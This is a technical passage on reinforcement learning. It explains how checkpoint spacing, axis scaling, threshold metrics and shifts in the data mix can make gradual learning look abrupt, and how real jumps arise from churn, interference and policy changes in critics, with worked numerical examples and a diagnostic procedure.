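A gradual change can look abrupt if the checkpoints are far apart. In the Crafter table, the agent's success rate for collecting iron jumps from 0.9 to 76.5 percent between two rows, but PPO ran about 1,370 rounds of training between them. The AlphaZero timings are similarly imprecise. McGrath and colleagues say in one passage that mobility enters the value output at 32,000 steps, and in another that it enters between 10,000 and 30,000.

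The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how sudden a change looks. If a success rate rises steadily from 0 to 100 percent over 10 billion steps, it is 1 percent at 100 million steps and 10 percent at 1 billion. On a logarithmic axis, almost the whole rise falls in the last section of the plot and looks like a sudden breakthrough. A linear axis can make early changes look more abrupt. AlphaZero's burst of opening knowledge lasted 35,000 steps, which is 3.5 percent of the width of a linear plot of the full run.

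Pass-or-fail scores can turn a steady change into a jump. Suppose a critic passes an ordering test if the estimate for the right state exceeds the others, and that this margin varies between states with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average margin grows by the same amount at every checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Average margin | States that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 2% |
| 2 | −0.02 | 16% |
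| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 98% |

If the margin later grows to 0.5, the score can hardly change. Plotting the margin as well as the success rate avoids both problems.

A critic's test score can jump between checkpoints even if the critic stays the same, because the mix of states in the test data has changed. Suppose a critic passes a test in 90 percent of cave states and 40 percent of grassland states. If the share of cave states rises from 10 to 80 percent because the agent has learned to dig, the overall score rises from 45 to 80 percent. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same human games for every checkpoint.

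### Churn and interference

Other sudden changes are real. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so an update for one state also changes its estimates for others. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect interference. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call the resulting changes in states outside the training batch churn, and give an approximate formula for a small update. For a critic V, it is:

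change in V(s̄) ≈ η δ × [ gradient of V at s · gradient of V at s̄ ]

The network trains on state s with learning rate η and temporal-difference error δ. Its value estimates for s and another state s̄ change together if their gradients with respect to the network's weights point in similar directions.

A critic might add one weight for a diamond and another for a pickaxe, both starting at 0. Suppose the agent mines a diamond with a pickaxe, and the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise to 0.1. The critic's estimate rises to 0.2 for the two objects together, but it also rises to 0.1 for a diamond without a pickaxe, a case the agent has learned nothing about. A neural critic could go through a similar stage before it learned the combination. At that stage, it would already pass the ordering test, but its interaction contrast would still be near zero. Plotting the contrast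 across checkpoints could therefore show when the critic learned the combination.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly updates to the value function change an agent's decisions. They trained two kinds of Q-learning agent on 15 Atari games and compared the highest-valued action in each state before and after a single update. That action changed in about 9 percent of states for one kind of agent and 6 percent for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 percent of states, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the action still changed in about 5 percent of states per update.

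To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues tried fixing the training data and replacing the usual targets with observed returns, but churn stayed high in both cases. It dropped sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. A method that widened the gaps between action values also reduced churn, which suggests that many of the changes were between actions with nearly equal values. If two actions are valued at 0.500 and 0.499, a tiny update can reverse their order. The share of changed actions counts such a reversal however small the change in value, so it does not show that value estimates moved by large amounts. An analyst who tests which action a Q-network prefers should still average the results over several neighbouring checkpoints.

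Tang and Berseth showed that churn can build on itself, because changed values alter the policy, and the altered policy then changes the targets for later value updates. Penalising changes to the network's outputs on a separate batch of states reduced churn and often improved performance, in both Q-learning and PPO. For PPO they penalised changes in the policy rather than the critic, so those results don't show how much the critic churns.

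Interference changes during training. Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one state at a time and recorded how its predictions changed for all the others. In games with frequent rewards, agents trained with temporal-difference learning ended up with less interference than an untrained network, and their updates came to resemble those of a lookup table. In such games, jumps caused by interference may therefore be more common early in training, although Schaul and colleagues found that small reversals can continue to the end.

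Lyle and colleagues also explain why temporal-difference learning may acquire some parts of the value function before others. For a table of values under a fixed policy, they split the error into components, some of which vary smoothly from one state to the next and others sharply. With γ = 0.99, a component that reverses its sign at every step shrinks 199 times as fast as one that is the same in every state. The critic may therefore learn the differences between successive states long before it learns the overall level of the values. Learning from observed returns shrinks all components at the same rate. AlphaZero learned from the results of games, so the order in which it acquired concepts may not carry over to a PPO critic.

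*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes how such changes can affect a whole training run, using a PPO agent in the Four Rooms grid. At iteration 90, the agent suddenly forgot part of what it had learned, and at iteration 100 it overexplored a corner whose value the critic had overestimated. The paper attributes the problem to the critic generalising wrongly between states. Average value later recovered, but only because the agent had learned to avoid the affected room. A version that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it overestimated less and learned the best route.

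A change in the policy can also cause a jump. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that a small change in a policy's weights can greatly change the true values in continuous control tasks, while the critic's estimates change smoothly and lag behind the true values. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) adds that a new policy visits different states, so the critic must evaluate states it has not trained on recently. According to *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026), this problem lessens as the policy stabilizes and the data become nearly stationary.

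To find the source of a jump in value estimates between two checkpoints, an analyst can run both policies from the same fixed states and compare the returns with both critics' estimates. Suppose the average estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If the average return also rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the higher estimate reflects a real improvement in the policy. If the return stays at 0.2, the new estimate is too high, and interference is a likely cause. If the return was already 0.6 at the first checkpoint, the old estimate was too low and later training corrected it. The analyst can then restart training from the first checkpoint with the data in a different random order. A jump that depends on a few unlucky updates should move or disappear, while one that reflects a stage of learning should happen again at roughly the same point.
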